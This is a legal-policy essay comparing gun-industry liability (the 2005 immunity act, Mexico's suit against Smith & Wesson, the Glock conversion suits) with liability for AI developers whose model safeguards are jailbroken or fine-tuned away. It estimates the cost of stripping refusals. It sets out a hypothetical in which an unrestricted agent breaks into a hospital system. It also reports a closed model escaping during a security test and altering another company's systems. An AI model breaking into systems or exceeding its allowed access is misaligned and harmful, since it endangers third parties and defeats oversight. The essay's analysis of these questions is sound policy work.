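Makers of moulding machines and forklifts had to defend the guard cases one by one, but a federal statute stops most similar lawsuits against American gun makers at the outset. Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005, after plaintiffs had repeatedly sued to make the industry pay for gun crime. Several states have since passed laws to get around it, and much of the dispute concerns a pistol that criminals can convert into a machine gun in minutes.

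### What the immunity statute blocks

The act protects licensed makers and sellers of guns and ammunition from civil suits over harm that results from "the criminal or unlawful misuse" of their products. It applies in state and federal courts and covers suits for damages, injunctions or fines. It has six exceptions, three of which matter for altered products.

One of them is negligent entrustment, the claim that Judge Fuchsberg would have allowed over the bead machine. It lets a victim sue a seller who supplied a gun to someone the seller knew, or reasonably should have known, was likely to use it dangerously.

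The predicate exception covers a maker or seller that knowingly violated a state or federal statute on selling or marketing guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Everytown Law's *Predicate Exception* explains that the exception does not create a right to sue, so a victim still needs a claim under some other law.

The design exception allows claims over a defect if somebody used the gun as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. But if the gun fired because of a "volitional act that constituted a criminal offense", that act counts as the sole proximate cause of the injury. In *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009), a 13-year-old shot and killed a friend with his father's pistol, which he thought was unloaded. The friend's parents argued that the pistol needed better safety features, but the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against them because the boy's act was a criminal offence,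 even though he had not meant to hurt anyone. Unlike the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the gun statute ends the design claim even if the maker foresaw the crime and could have prevented it cheaply.

If AI developers had the same protection, the patient's design claim would fail in every version of the hospital case, because the attack was a crime. She might still have a negligent entrustment claim in the jailbreak version. In the fine-tuning version, she could recover only the user's $500,000 unless the developer had broken a statute on releasing models.

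Neither side is content with the act. Everytown Law's *PLCAA Manual* (2026), a guide from a gun control group's lawyers, argues that the act has ended some deserving cases but emphasizes that its immunity is not absolute. A discussion draft from the U.S. Senate (2026) would narrow the predicate exception to exclude claims based on nuisance or negligence, even when a statute creates them.

### Mexico's suit against the gun makers

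The US Supreme Court interpreted the act in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* in June 2025. Mexico had sued seven American gun makers and a distributor over the guns that reach its drug cartels. The First Circuit's January 2024 ruling in *Estados Unidos Mexicanos v. Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc*, which the Supreme Court reversed, sets out the allegations. Mexico estimated that traffickers brought in between 342,000 and 597,000 of these companies' guns each year. It said the makers kept supplying dealers they knew to be sources of trafficked guns, and chose designs that appealed to cartels. It also said the guns were easy to convert into fully automatic weapons and had serial numbers that were easy to remove.

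Because the act blocks ordinary negligence claims, Mexico relied on the predicate exception and accused the makers of aiding and abetting illegal sales by dealers. To aid and abet a crime, the helper must take part in it and want it to succeed, so knowing about the crime is not enough.

All nine justices ruled against Mexico. Justice Kagan's opinion, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), compares two earlier cases. In *Direct Sales* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 morphine tablets a month, when an average doctor needed no more than 400 weaker ones a year. The pharmacy gave him discounts for his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, although federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier.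 In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court dismissed a suit against social media companies whose services the terrorist group ISIS had used. It did so because the companies had treated ISIS like any other user and had at most "stood back and watched".

Kagan thought the gun makers were much closer to Twitter. Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale or named the dealers responsible. The makers sold to everyone on the same terms, through independent distributors, and their failure to police dealers was an omission. On design, she reasoned that many law-abiding people buy military-style rifles and that federal law does not require serial numbers that cannot be defaced, but she did not address conversion in that reasoning.

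An AI developer that releases a general-purpose model, knowing that some users will remove its refusals, resembles the gun makers in this case. A business would resemble the pharmacy if it advertised a model without refusals to would-be hackers, then gave its heaviest users discounts and technical help. But the patient needs to prove this kind of participation only if a statute bars her negligence claim. Otherwise, she can win by proving that the developer was careless, even if it did not want the attack to happen.

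Two concurring justices disagreed about how far the predicate exception goes. Justice Thomas suggested that a plaintiff may need an earlier court finding that the maker broke the law. Justice Jackson emphasised that Congress wanted legislatures, not courts, to set the industry's duties. On her view, Mexico lost because no legislature had prohibited the practices it pointed to, and a state can help future plaintiffs by prohibiting them.

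### The Glock suits

The pistols Glock sells to the public fire once per trigger pull. A dime-sized device, often called a switch or an auto sear, makes many of them fire continuously. The ATF, the federal firearms bureau, treats the device itself as an illegal machine gun. According to the allegations in the Circuit Court for Baltimore City's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), the device costs as little as $20 and some Glock models take less than five minutes to convert. Police in Baltimore recovered 35 converted Glocks during arrests in 2023 and 65 in 2024. Nationally, police recovered 658 suspected conversion devices in 2019 and 5,816 in 2023, according to ATF figures quoted in *The Strongest Argument Against Maryland's Glock Ban*, a blog post by the retailer Cat Outdoors.

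Chicago sued Glock in March 2024 under a 2023 Illinois law that holds gun companies liable for conduct that endangers the public. The City of Chicago (2024) called the suit the first of its kind. Minnesota filed a similar suit in December 2024, and Baltimore and Maryland did so in February 2025. New Jersey's attorney general also has a similar case.

The complaints rest on what Glock knew and what it could have changed. Baltimore and Maryland allege that Glock's founder test-fired a converted pistol in the 1980s and that people have since mailed conversion devices to the company's headquarters. They also say that several competitors' pistols are harder to convert and that Glock could alter its design without making its guns less safe or too expensive. New Jersey adds that Glock has shown in Europe that it knows how to do so.

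These plaintiffs have better evidence of a safer design than Fred Brown had against the heater company, because they can point to rival pistols already on sale.

Glock answers that its pistols are safe when it sells them and that criminals create the danger afterwards. It argues that Congress passed the 2005 act to stop suits like these, and that the shooter's crime is the sole proximate cause of any injury.

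Judge Lisa Adubato of the Superior Court of New Jersey rejected these arguments in her *Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). She found that the state had plausibly alleged knowing violations of specific New Jersey statutes, which Mexico had failed to do. One is a 2022 law requiring gun companies to use reasonable controls. Glock says this law also treats a company's conduct as a proximate cause of the harm even when a criminal intervenes, and objects that New Jersey has thereby removed a requirement of the federal act by statute.

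Adubato also let the state argue that the pistol's design was defective. In New Jersey, objectively foreseeable misuse does not excuse a manufacturer, and Glock allegedly knew how easily criminals could convert its guns. The ruling follows the approach New Jersey's Supreme Court took in *Soler* and *Brown*. A New York court that applied *Robinson* to the same facts would probably ask only whether the pistol was safe when it left the factory.

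Part of her reasoning is open to challenge. She thought the allegation that Glock "deliberately designed" its guns to be convertible came close to the culpable participation that the Supreme Court requires, but Mexico also alleged deliberate design choices and lost. New Jersey has a stronger argument under the statute it wrote for the gun industry, though courts have not settled which statutes count as "applicable" to gun sales. The Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* notes that the federal appeals court for the western states has excluded general public nuisance laws, which prohibit unreasonable interference with the rights of the public as a whole.

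Glock has so far failed to get these cases dismissed. Minnesota's suit survived in full, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against Glock* (2025), and a Cook County judge let Chicago's proceed in September 2025. Everytown Law's *In Major Victory for Public Safety, Baltimore & Maryland Lawsuit* (2026) counted the Baltimore ruling of March 2026 as the fifth refusal to dismiss a suit of this kind. The Chicago judge denied Glock's request for an early appeal in January 2026 and again that spring, according to Beecher Local's *Glock can't appeal judge's greenlighting of Chicago's 'switches' suit* (2026). Delaware sued in October, as Reynolds (2026) reported in *Jennings sues Glock gun manufacturer in first-of-its-kind automatic weapons case*.

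At this stage judges must assume the allegations are true, so these rulings don't establish that Glock did anything wrong. They also do little for an individual victim. The plaintiffs are governments, and the Baltimore plaintiffs want penalties, an order to stop sales, and money to repair the harm to the public. Someone shot by a criminal using a converted Glock would have to bring a separate claim and show that the 2005 act doesn't bar it.

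### Banning the sale of convertible designs

Federal regulators have sometimes treated easily converted guns as machine guns. The federal definition includes weapons that are designed to fire automatically or can be readily restored to do so. In Ruling 82-2, issued in 1982, the ATF applied this definition to the KG-9, a pistol sold as semiautomatic, because a simple change to the gun's own parts could make it fire automatically. It classed several similar guns the same way that year. The KG-9 ruling did not cover pistols already made. Glocks, however, need an added device to fire automatically, and the ATF has classed that device as the machine gun, while the unconverted pistol remains legal.

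California's Assembly Bill 1127 restricts the pistol itself. Since July 2026 it has prohibited licensed dealers from selling semiautomatic pistols that a person can readily convert with such a device. Maryland's ban on sales starts on January 1, 2027 and lets existing owners keep their pistols, according to Gun Talk's *Maryland Wants to Ban Every Glock Ever Made* (2026). Connecticut and New York have also passed bans.

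All of these laws face lawsuits. The US Justice Department sued California on the day its ban took effect (Zimmermann, 2026, *DOJ launches lawsuit over California's Glock ban after warning*). A judge refused that month to halt the ban (Edwards, 2026, *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*), and the department then filed for an injunction. Gun rights groups had already dropped a separate challenge in April. Glock sued Maryland in November (Knighton, 2026, *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban*).

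On September 30, 2026, the day before Connecticut's ban was due to start, Judge Kari Dooley blocked its enforcement while the case continues. She found that the state had not shown that the ban fits the nation's historical tradition of gun regulation, as the Supreme Court's 2022 *Bruen* decision requires. *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho* (Hutchison, 2026) quotes her question about why a pistol made on September 30 needs no regulation when an identical one made a day later is too dangerous to sell. The same question applies to the ATF's exemption for older KG-9s. It would also apply to a law restricting new open-weight releases, because equally capable models would already be in circulation.

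The wording of the bans also matters. Connecticut prohibits pistols that people can "readily" convert. Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague* reports Glock's argument that this either does not describe its guns or is unconstitutionally vague. Maryland identifies the guns by a specific internal part, which is clearer but easier for a manufacturer to design around. An AI law that prohibited models with easily removed refusals would have the same vagueness problem as Connecticut's ban, and it could cover nearly every open-weight model now available. A law based on what a model can do once its refusals are removed would cover fewer models, but it would require reliable tests.

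### The case for each approach

Gun makers defend immunity as fair. Noel Francisco, who argued for them in the Mexico case, told the ABA Journal that they should not be held responsible for criminals who misuse a lawful product that millions of Americans buy. Congress also worried that damages awards would regulate the industry without a vote in any legislature, and that honest buyers could lose access to guns. The argument for immunity is strongest when the maker could have prevented the misuse only by stopping sales, and much weaker when a small design change would have prevented it, because immunity also protects a company that refused to make the change.

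Victims' lawyers and the states suing Glock want companies to be liable when they know how easily their products can be converted. Liability puts pressure on the party that controls the design and, unlike a ban, could compensate the people harmed. But lawsuits are slow, and a company cannot know in advance what design a jury will consider reasonable. Chicago's case had still not reached trial by spring 2026, more than two years after the city first sued.

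Supporters of bans on easily converted pistols want to act before anyone is shot. LifeBridge Health (2026), a hospital system in Baltimore, told Maryland legislators that their bill would help prevent needless harm. The state's attorney general suggested that courts might consider such a pistol poorly suited to lawful self-defence. Opponents reply that conversion switches are already illegal and that the ban takes pistols from people who would never convert them. The Firearms Policy Coalition's *FPC Files Motion to Enjoin Maryland Glock Ban* (2026) calls these pistols among the most popular firearms in the country.

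| Approach | Who decides, and when | What the injured person can get | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity with exceptions | Congress, before any harm | Damages from the criminal; from the maker only if an exception applies | A developer owes nothing for a user's crime unless it knowingly entrusted the model to a dangerous person or broke a law on releasing models |
| Liability for a design known to be easily converted | Judges and juries, after the harm | Damages from the maker, with proof of a defect or a statutory violation and of causation | A developer pays if it knew its safeguards came off easily and failed to use a workable alternative |
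| Ban on sales | A legislature, before the harm | Nothing, though the injury may never happen | A developer may not publish a model that is too dangerous once somebody removes its refusals |

A state can combine these approaches. Maryland has a ban and a liability statute and is suing Glock, all while a federal immunity act is in force.

### How far the comparison goes

The patient would need evidence like that against Glock, which covers years of warnings, a cheap and quick alteration, and competing pistols that resist it better. She could find similar evidence about hosted models, since FAR.AI found that some cost far more to jailbreak than others. She would have more trouble with an open-weight model, because no competing open-weight model resists alteration better.

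A switch lets a Glock pistol fire automatically, which it could not do when Glock sold it. Removing a model's refusals usually exposes abilities that the developer already trained into it, so an AI developer cannot argue as easily as Glock that criminals created the dangerous product. But few civilians have a lawful reason to convert a pistol, so a conversion-proof design would barely affect honest owners. Stronger safeguards on an AI model could burden many more honest users, and a jury would have to count that against the alternative designs.

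Glock can also point out that the law already punishes people just for possessing a switch. American law does not generally prohibit possessing a model whose refusals have been removed, so the police often could not act against the owner of an altered copy until that person did something illegal.

Distribution also differs. A new gun reaches its buyer through a licensed dealer, who has to run a background check and can refuse the sale. Kagan counted the chain of distributors and dealers in the makers' favour because it kept them two steps away from the illegal sales. The provider of a hosted model often has no such distance, since it may deal with the attacker directly and process every request he makes. The publisher of an open-weight model has no dealer to check the user and no contact with him afterwards. His altered copy can also be duplicated at almost no cost, whereas a trafficker has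 to move each gun across a border.

Serial numbers help investigators trace a recovered gun to its first retail buyer, although Mexico complained that criminals could remove them. Every downloaded copy of an open-weight model is identical, so no copy has an equivalent identifier. For a hosted model, account records serve much the same purpose as serial numbers, as long as the provider keeps them.

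The Second Amendment makes gun bans unusually hard to defend. The 2005 act also lists protecting citizens' access to guns among its purposes, a justification for immunity that similar proposals for AI developers would lack. No amendment protects AI models in the same way, so developers would probably argue that publishing a model is speech, much as some already argue about chatbot output.

If Glock changed its design tomorrow, criminals could still convert the pistols it has already sold, and Maryland's law leaves those with their owners. Developers of open-weight models likewise cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. The provider of a hosted model can still change it, so if the provider knows about a jailbreak and leaves it open, it is choosing to keep supplying the unsafe version.

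## Does publishing a model's weights change who should pay?

A developer that publishes a model's weights may face less legal risk than a competitor that keeps its model on its own computers. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) attribute this to ordinary negligence law. A developer that has given up control can argue that it was not a proximate cause of what others did with the model, and that nobody can build a safeguard that survives in a product anyone may alter. The type of release that is hardest to undo may therefore carry the least legal risk for the developer, which Nobel and colleagues consider a perverse incentive.

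Open-source licences almost always disclaim liability too, but the patient in the hospital case has not accepted one.

### The case for lighter liability

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, thinks responsibility should depend on control. In *Responsibility follows control*, published on his website, dri.es, in July 2026, he argued that publishing a model's weights divides up decisions that the provider of a hosted model makes alone. He would hold the developer responsible for testing and releasing the model, a business for the permissions it gives its AI agent, and the user for deliberate misuse. He compares this to Drupal, where the owner of a fraudulent website is to blame for the fraud, but the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles security flaws in its own code.

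On this view, the developer in the fine-tuning version owes less than the provider in the jailbreak version, but it is still responsible for its decision to publish the weights.

Sellers are usually made to pay for injuries partly because they can spread the cost among their customers by raising prices, which a developer that charges nothing cannot do. Nobel and colleagues worry about individuals and small teams, who rarely have insurance or the money to defend a lawsuit. If these developers stopped publishing, the largest companies would gain. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* makes a related complaint about laws that exempt only small models. Developers of open models above the size limit could face "uncertain and indeterminate liability", judged mostly by customs that closed-model companies developed for themselves.

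People other than the developer receive most of the benefit of an open release. They can run the model cheaply, adapt it, and keep their data on their own servers. Even Dario Amodei, whose company sells closed models, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good in a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website. Ramakrishnan's argument about lost public benefits therefore applies more strongly to a developer that gives its model away.

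### Why giving up control is a weak excuse

A developer that publishes a model's weights chooses to give up control, knowing that people will remove the refusals. Its lack of control is therefore a weak defense, just as a hosted provider that deleted its own monitoring system could hardly argue that it had no way to see an attack.

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), law professor Bryan Choi rejects the idea that open release deserves an exemption from liability. He traces that idea to charitable immunity, a doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits until most American courts abandoned it in the twentieth century. A charity hospital that carelessly injures a patient now has to pay, however much good it does. Choi thinks a public gift of software or AI should be treated the same way, because its benefits do not remove the reasons for requiring care.

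*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares ordinary code with donated food and blood. Judges gave donors no special treatment, but legislatures later gave them limited protection. The federal Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act of 1996, for instance, protects people who donate food in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent or cause harm intentionally. A similar statute for open-weight models would protect a hobbyist who had overlooked a danger. It would probably not protect a company that published a model after its own tests showed that a tampered copy could cripple a hospital network.

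Many open-weight models serve a commercial purpose. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Alibaba uses its free Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud business. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K3 model but requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and its revenue from selling access has reportedly tripled since the release. These companies can spread the cost of injuries among paying customers, so the argument about small teams remains good only for small teams.

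Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that safeguards on open models are not pointless just because anybody can remove them. People can remove safeguards from closed models as well, and he says this does not excuse a developer for leaving them out. He points to Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and he sees no reason to exempt it from the same testing.

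His reply is more convincing about testing than about damages. Publishing the weights doesn't change the negligence rule, so the patient must still show that the developer was careless. Nearly all her evidence would be about the testing and the decision to publish.

Nobel and colleagues point out that published safety tests and operating records create a paper trail for plaintiffs, so the threat of liability may discourage the kinds of openness that make a model easier to check. They suggest protecting developers who disclose such material while penalising the reckless distribution of dangerous components. The protection would have to be narrow, because keeping the tests out of court would take away the patient's best evidence.

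### Does a release add danger to what already exists?

Defenders of open release often say that an attacker could have done the same thing with other tools. In 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, turned this argument into a method for judging open models by their marginal risk, the danger they add to what people could already do with closed models, web searches and other existing technology. The analyst picks a specific threat, considers how serious it already is and how well current defences work, then looks for evidence that open models make it worse. The paper reviewed published research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added.

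Buytaert uses a version of this test to decide when a government should block a release. He thinks the government should have clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country or website. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would. He uses "catastrophic" to mean mass casualties or something comparable. One patient's injury falls far below that, so a release that shouldn't be blocked under his test could still have been careless towards her.

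Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026, is within one generation of the best American models by independent measures that Sharma cites. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, found it well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. But according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the agencies found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. An attacker may not need to remove the safeguards from such a model, and in that case its developer couldn't blame a modifier for the harm.

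Whether the marginal-risk test still favours release depends on what K3 is compared with. K3 adds little raw ability beyond the best hosted models, but those models come with filters and account suspensions, so the fair comparison is with what an attacker can actually get out of them. Jailbreaking the best-defended models takes skill or a fair amount of money, while FAR.AI's automated attacks on the worst-defended cost $24. An open release adds much less danger while a hosted model of similar ability is that easy to jailbreak.

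Each open-weight model may be only slightly more capable than the one before, so each release adds little danger even though the total grows from year to year. A developer sued over the latest model would argue that its predecessor could have done much the same harm. This defence is much weaker for the first developer to publish a model that can do a particular kind of damage than for those who follow.

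The test still supports publishing most open-weight models, which are far from the frontier, but that is no longer automatic for the most capable ones. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the UK AI Security Institute's warning that defenders have only "a short window to prepare" before today's best cyber capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

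### The American dispute over Chinese models

K3's release set off an argument in Washington about whether to restrict open-weight models, the most capable of which are Chinese. On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the release had revived attempts within the administration to keep such models out of American companies. Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others replied four days later with a public letter. It urged the United States to build a strong open ecosystem of its own and warned that restrictions could stifle competition or drive innovation abroad, according to Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (2026). More than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed.

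Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei denied it, arguing that a ban on use by American companies would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he says an attack might take far less time to develop than a vaccine.

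Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the administration's unpublished August framework for reviewing powerful models includes a provision that nothing in it should restrict open models after their developers release them. Restrictions on Chinese models became a separate negotiation. By November, officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company but were considering a milder measure requiring US companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

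In 2025 the administration considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. Sharma reported in September 2026 that an order making companies liable for hosting was still under consideration.

### An altered copy changes hands

Harm can happen without anyone at the end of the chain intending it. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an open-weight model until it stops refusing and uploads the copy to a model-sharing site, or hub, such as Hugging Face. A company that maintains computer networks builds an agent on the copy. One of its technicians asks the agent to recover missing settings from a device that connects to the hospital. The agent breaks into a locked system, where the original model would have stopped. The network goes down, and the patient is injured as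 before.

| Party | What it probably knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | That people would remove the refusals, but not who or when | Tested a tampered copy before release; published in stages or not at all |
| Hobbyist | That this copy no longer refuses | Said so plainly; shared it only with researchers; kept it private |
| Hub | Often only what the uploader wrote, unless somebody complained | Required a label; restricted downloads; removed the copy after a complaint |
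| Company | Whatever the model's page said and its own tests showed | Used the original; tested the copy; kept the agent off other organisations' networks |
| Technician | Nothing about the model | Very little |

The technician probably owes nothing, because a reasonable person in his position would have trusted the tool his employer gave him. The patient's best claim is against the company, which could have used the safer original model for free and had no reason to let the agent reach the hospital's systems. Nobel and colleagues propose a "duty to inquire" for users of open models, which would grow with the risk of the use and include reading the model's documentation. Such a duty should hold a network company to a high standard. Businesses can take some care over a model they did not build. Thomson Reuters, for example, told its own news agency that it had "substantially retrained" the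 Chinese model it uses and runs it entirely within its own infrastructure.

The company has little excuse if the page described the copy as unrestricted, but the hobbyist bears more of the blame if he left that out. Some people have good reasons to share such copies, such as studying how refusals work, and an honest label would not hinder them. But the hobbyist may be anonymous, and he is unlikely to have $10 million.

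The hub is the hardest case. Nobel and colleagues discuss letting courts hold hosts liable for foreseeable misuse they could have prevented, but worry that this would discourage companies from providing an essential service. A hub cannot test everything people upload, but it can respond to complaints. Nobel and colleagues cite a December 2024 post by David Evan Harris, who reported that Hugging Face had refused to take down projects built on datasets containing large amounts of child sexual abuse material. A patient who could show that the hub had ignored a specific warning about this copy would have a plausible negligence claim. The hub would probably invoke Section 230, and its argument would be stronger than a chatbot company's because somebody else made the file.

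Services that run models for their customers bear more responsibility than hubs do. Even Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on open models, says firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act.

### When does an altered copy count as a new model?

Lawmakers have tried to define how much someone must change a model before becoming responsible for it. Under California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations), at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model. A copy altered below that threshold would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer's duty of care would have extended to it.

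Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Their duties then cover only the modification.

Some arithmetic shows how far below both lines the removal of refusals falls. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token:

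operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, a third of which is 4 × 10²⁵. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens, or 30,000 a step. At that rate, removing refusals in 500 steps would use 15 million tokens. The costs below assume $3 an hour for a chip that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

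| | Operations | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's line for a new model | 3 × 10²⁵ | $10 million |
| EU line for this model | 4 × 10²⁵ | None set |
| Removing refusals (15 million tokens) | 9 × 10¹⁹ | About $250 |
| Restoring filtered knowledge (300 million tokens) | 1.8 × 10²¹ | About $5,000 |

The modifier would have to do more than 300,000 times as much computing to reach California's threshold, and more than 400,000 times as much to reach the EU's. Changing the assumptions tenfold either way makes no practical difference. The parameter count cancels out of the EU ratio, leaving only the number of tokens used in fine-tuning relative to the number used in the original training.

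Both thresholds measure effort, which is a reasonable guide to whether somebody has built new abilities into a model but a very poor guide to whether somebody has removed a safeguard. California would have kept the developer responsible for the hobbyist's copy, which would have given the developer a reason to care how easily the refusals could be removed. Under the EU guidelines, by contrast, the hobbyist is not a provider, and the original provider's duties concern the model it released.

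Neither line decides who compensates the patient. SB 1047's duty of care concerned mass casualties and other disasters, such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general would have enforced it. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) objects more broadly to rules of this kind and would shift attention from the technical characteristics of AI systems to the people who design, test and maintain them.

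Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose adding a risk check to the EU's approach. Their test combines a computing threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured check of whether the change introduces or increases a danger. The scanning would cover a hobbyist whose modification uses little computing, provided that risk alone is enough to meet the test. They also want the same test to apply in product liability, so that whoever substantially modifies a model becomes its "manufacturer" under the EU's revised directive and may have to pay for its defects. Small businesses would have simpler paperwork but would still be liable.

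Hacker and Holweg would determine who caused a harmful output by keeping an unmodified copy of the model and running the same test on it. If the original behaves properly, the fault probably lies with the modifier. This works well when a business's fine-tuning taught the model to give false medical advice. It works poorly in the hospital case, because the original would pass the test by refusing to attack a network, even though it already had the ability to do so and its refusals were removed for about $250. A fairer test would apply the same modest amount of fine-tuning to comparable models and check whether their refusals lasted longer.

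Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that fine-tuning is "capability reconfiguration", an act that changes a model's limits and risks, rather than ordinary use. Zhang would base liability on who could control those changes. The modifier would owe a duty of care throughout fine-tuning, answer separately for the data used, and be responsible for new abilities that a reasonable person would have foreseen. The modifier would also have to disclose risks and keep records.

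The disclosure rule would help most in the chain above, because the network company would learn what it was downloading. The rest suits businesses better than anonymous hobbyists, who will not keep records that a future plaintiff could use. Williams and colleagues expect the law will need to make original developers reduce the risks of modification, partly because modifiers are numerous and varied. They would regulate modifiers directly only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Their view supports keeping the developer partly responsible in the hospital case, even when the hobbyist counts as a manufacturer.

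### Developers beyond a court's reach

The patient may be unable to effectively sue the company that made the model. An American court needs a sufficient connection between the defendant and the state where she sues, and she can collect a judgment only from assets that a court can seize. A foreign developer that only posted a free file on a public site could dispute the connection and might have no such assets. Moonshot would be easier to sue and collect from, because it sells access to its models and requires large hosting businesses to sign agreements with it. Money that American customers owed it could, in principle, go towards a judgment.

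Liability can also shift from a manufacturer to a seller. Texas generally protects a seller that did not make a defective product, but not if the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. If a court accepted that an AI model was a product, a rule like that would make an American company that sold a product built on a foreign model liable in the developer's place. The proposed order on hosting Chinese models would have worked similarly for security breaches.

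These rules apply to businesses, not to an attacker who runs his own copy. MacCarthy answers that even criminals need a hub to get the weights from or a cloud company to run them on, and American law can reach both. The size of a model like Kimi K3 supports his argument for now. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so few people could run it at home. A cloud company would normally have a record of anyone who rented the necessary machines, and the patient could use it to find the attacker. This would help her much less if a smaller model could do the same damage.

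Khawam (2026) also concludes, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, that controls can work after publication only if they target the right chokepoints. Sharma thinks a true download ban may be unlawful, and Nobel and colleagues note that courts might treat weights as protected speech, as a federal court did with source code in 1996.

Strict rules for American developers alone could push businesses towards models whose developers can't practically be sued. The three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were already Chinese in October 2026, according to AsiaOne. Making the business that deploys a model liable, wherever the model comes from, would avoid that problem. A business that chose a free model from a developer beyond the court's reach would have to account for being unable to recover damages from that developer.

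## What do current laws and bills say about altered AI systems?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes importers liable for defective products from manufacturers outside the EU, so people harmed by a defective AI model made elsewhere will be able to claim against a company in the EU. It replaces a 1985 products liability directive and applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from 9 December.

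The United States has no equivalent federal law. California has passed a short statute, and members of Congress have written several bills and drafts. Some of these proposals would make developers pay for harm done with their models, while others would protect developers when a user is to blame.

### Software as a product in Europe

The directive lists software as a product, alongside electricity and raw materials, so European courts will not have to decide whether software is a product, a question that divides American courts. Its recitals (the explanatory preamble) state that this applies whether customers install the software or use it through the cloud, so hosted models count too.

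If the hospital were in the EU, the patient would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the developer was careless. She could claim her $6 million in medical costs and lost earnings, plus whatever national law allows for pain. The hospital could not claim, because the directive protects only individuals.

Once she has made a plausible case, the court can also order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer fails to do so, the court presumes that the model was defective. The court must presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if she shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The developer can try to rebut either presumption. These rules suit AI cases well because the developer holds the test results and, for a hosted model, the logs.

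A developer cannot limit its liability to her by contract, so the disclaimers in open-source licences would not help it.

### When is a safeguard defective?

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect". Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, and developers foresee jailbreaks. But the recitals count misuse as foreseeable use only if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A planned attack on a hospital is very different from such a lapse, and the developer would argue that a criminal's jailbreak does not show that the model is defective.

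The patient could answer that people are entitled to expect safeguards against hacking to withstand hackers. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts towards a finding that it is defective. That provision would fit a filter sold separately as a security product better than it fits a model's refusals, because people use the model for other reasons. She could also compare the model with its rivals. A better product does not prove a defect by itself, but a model far easier to jailbreak than its competitors would be hard to defend.

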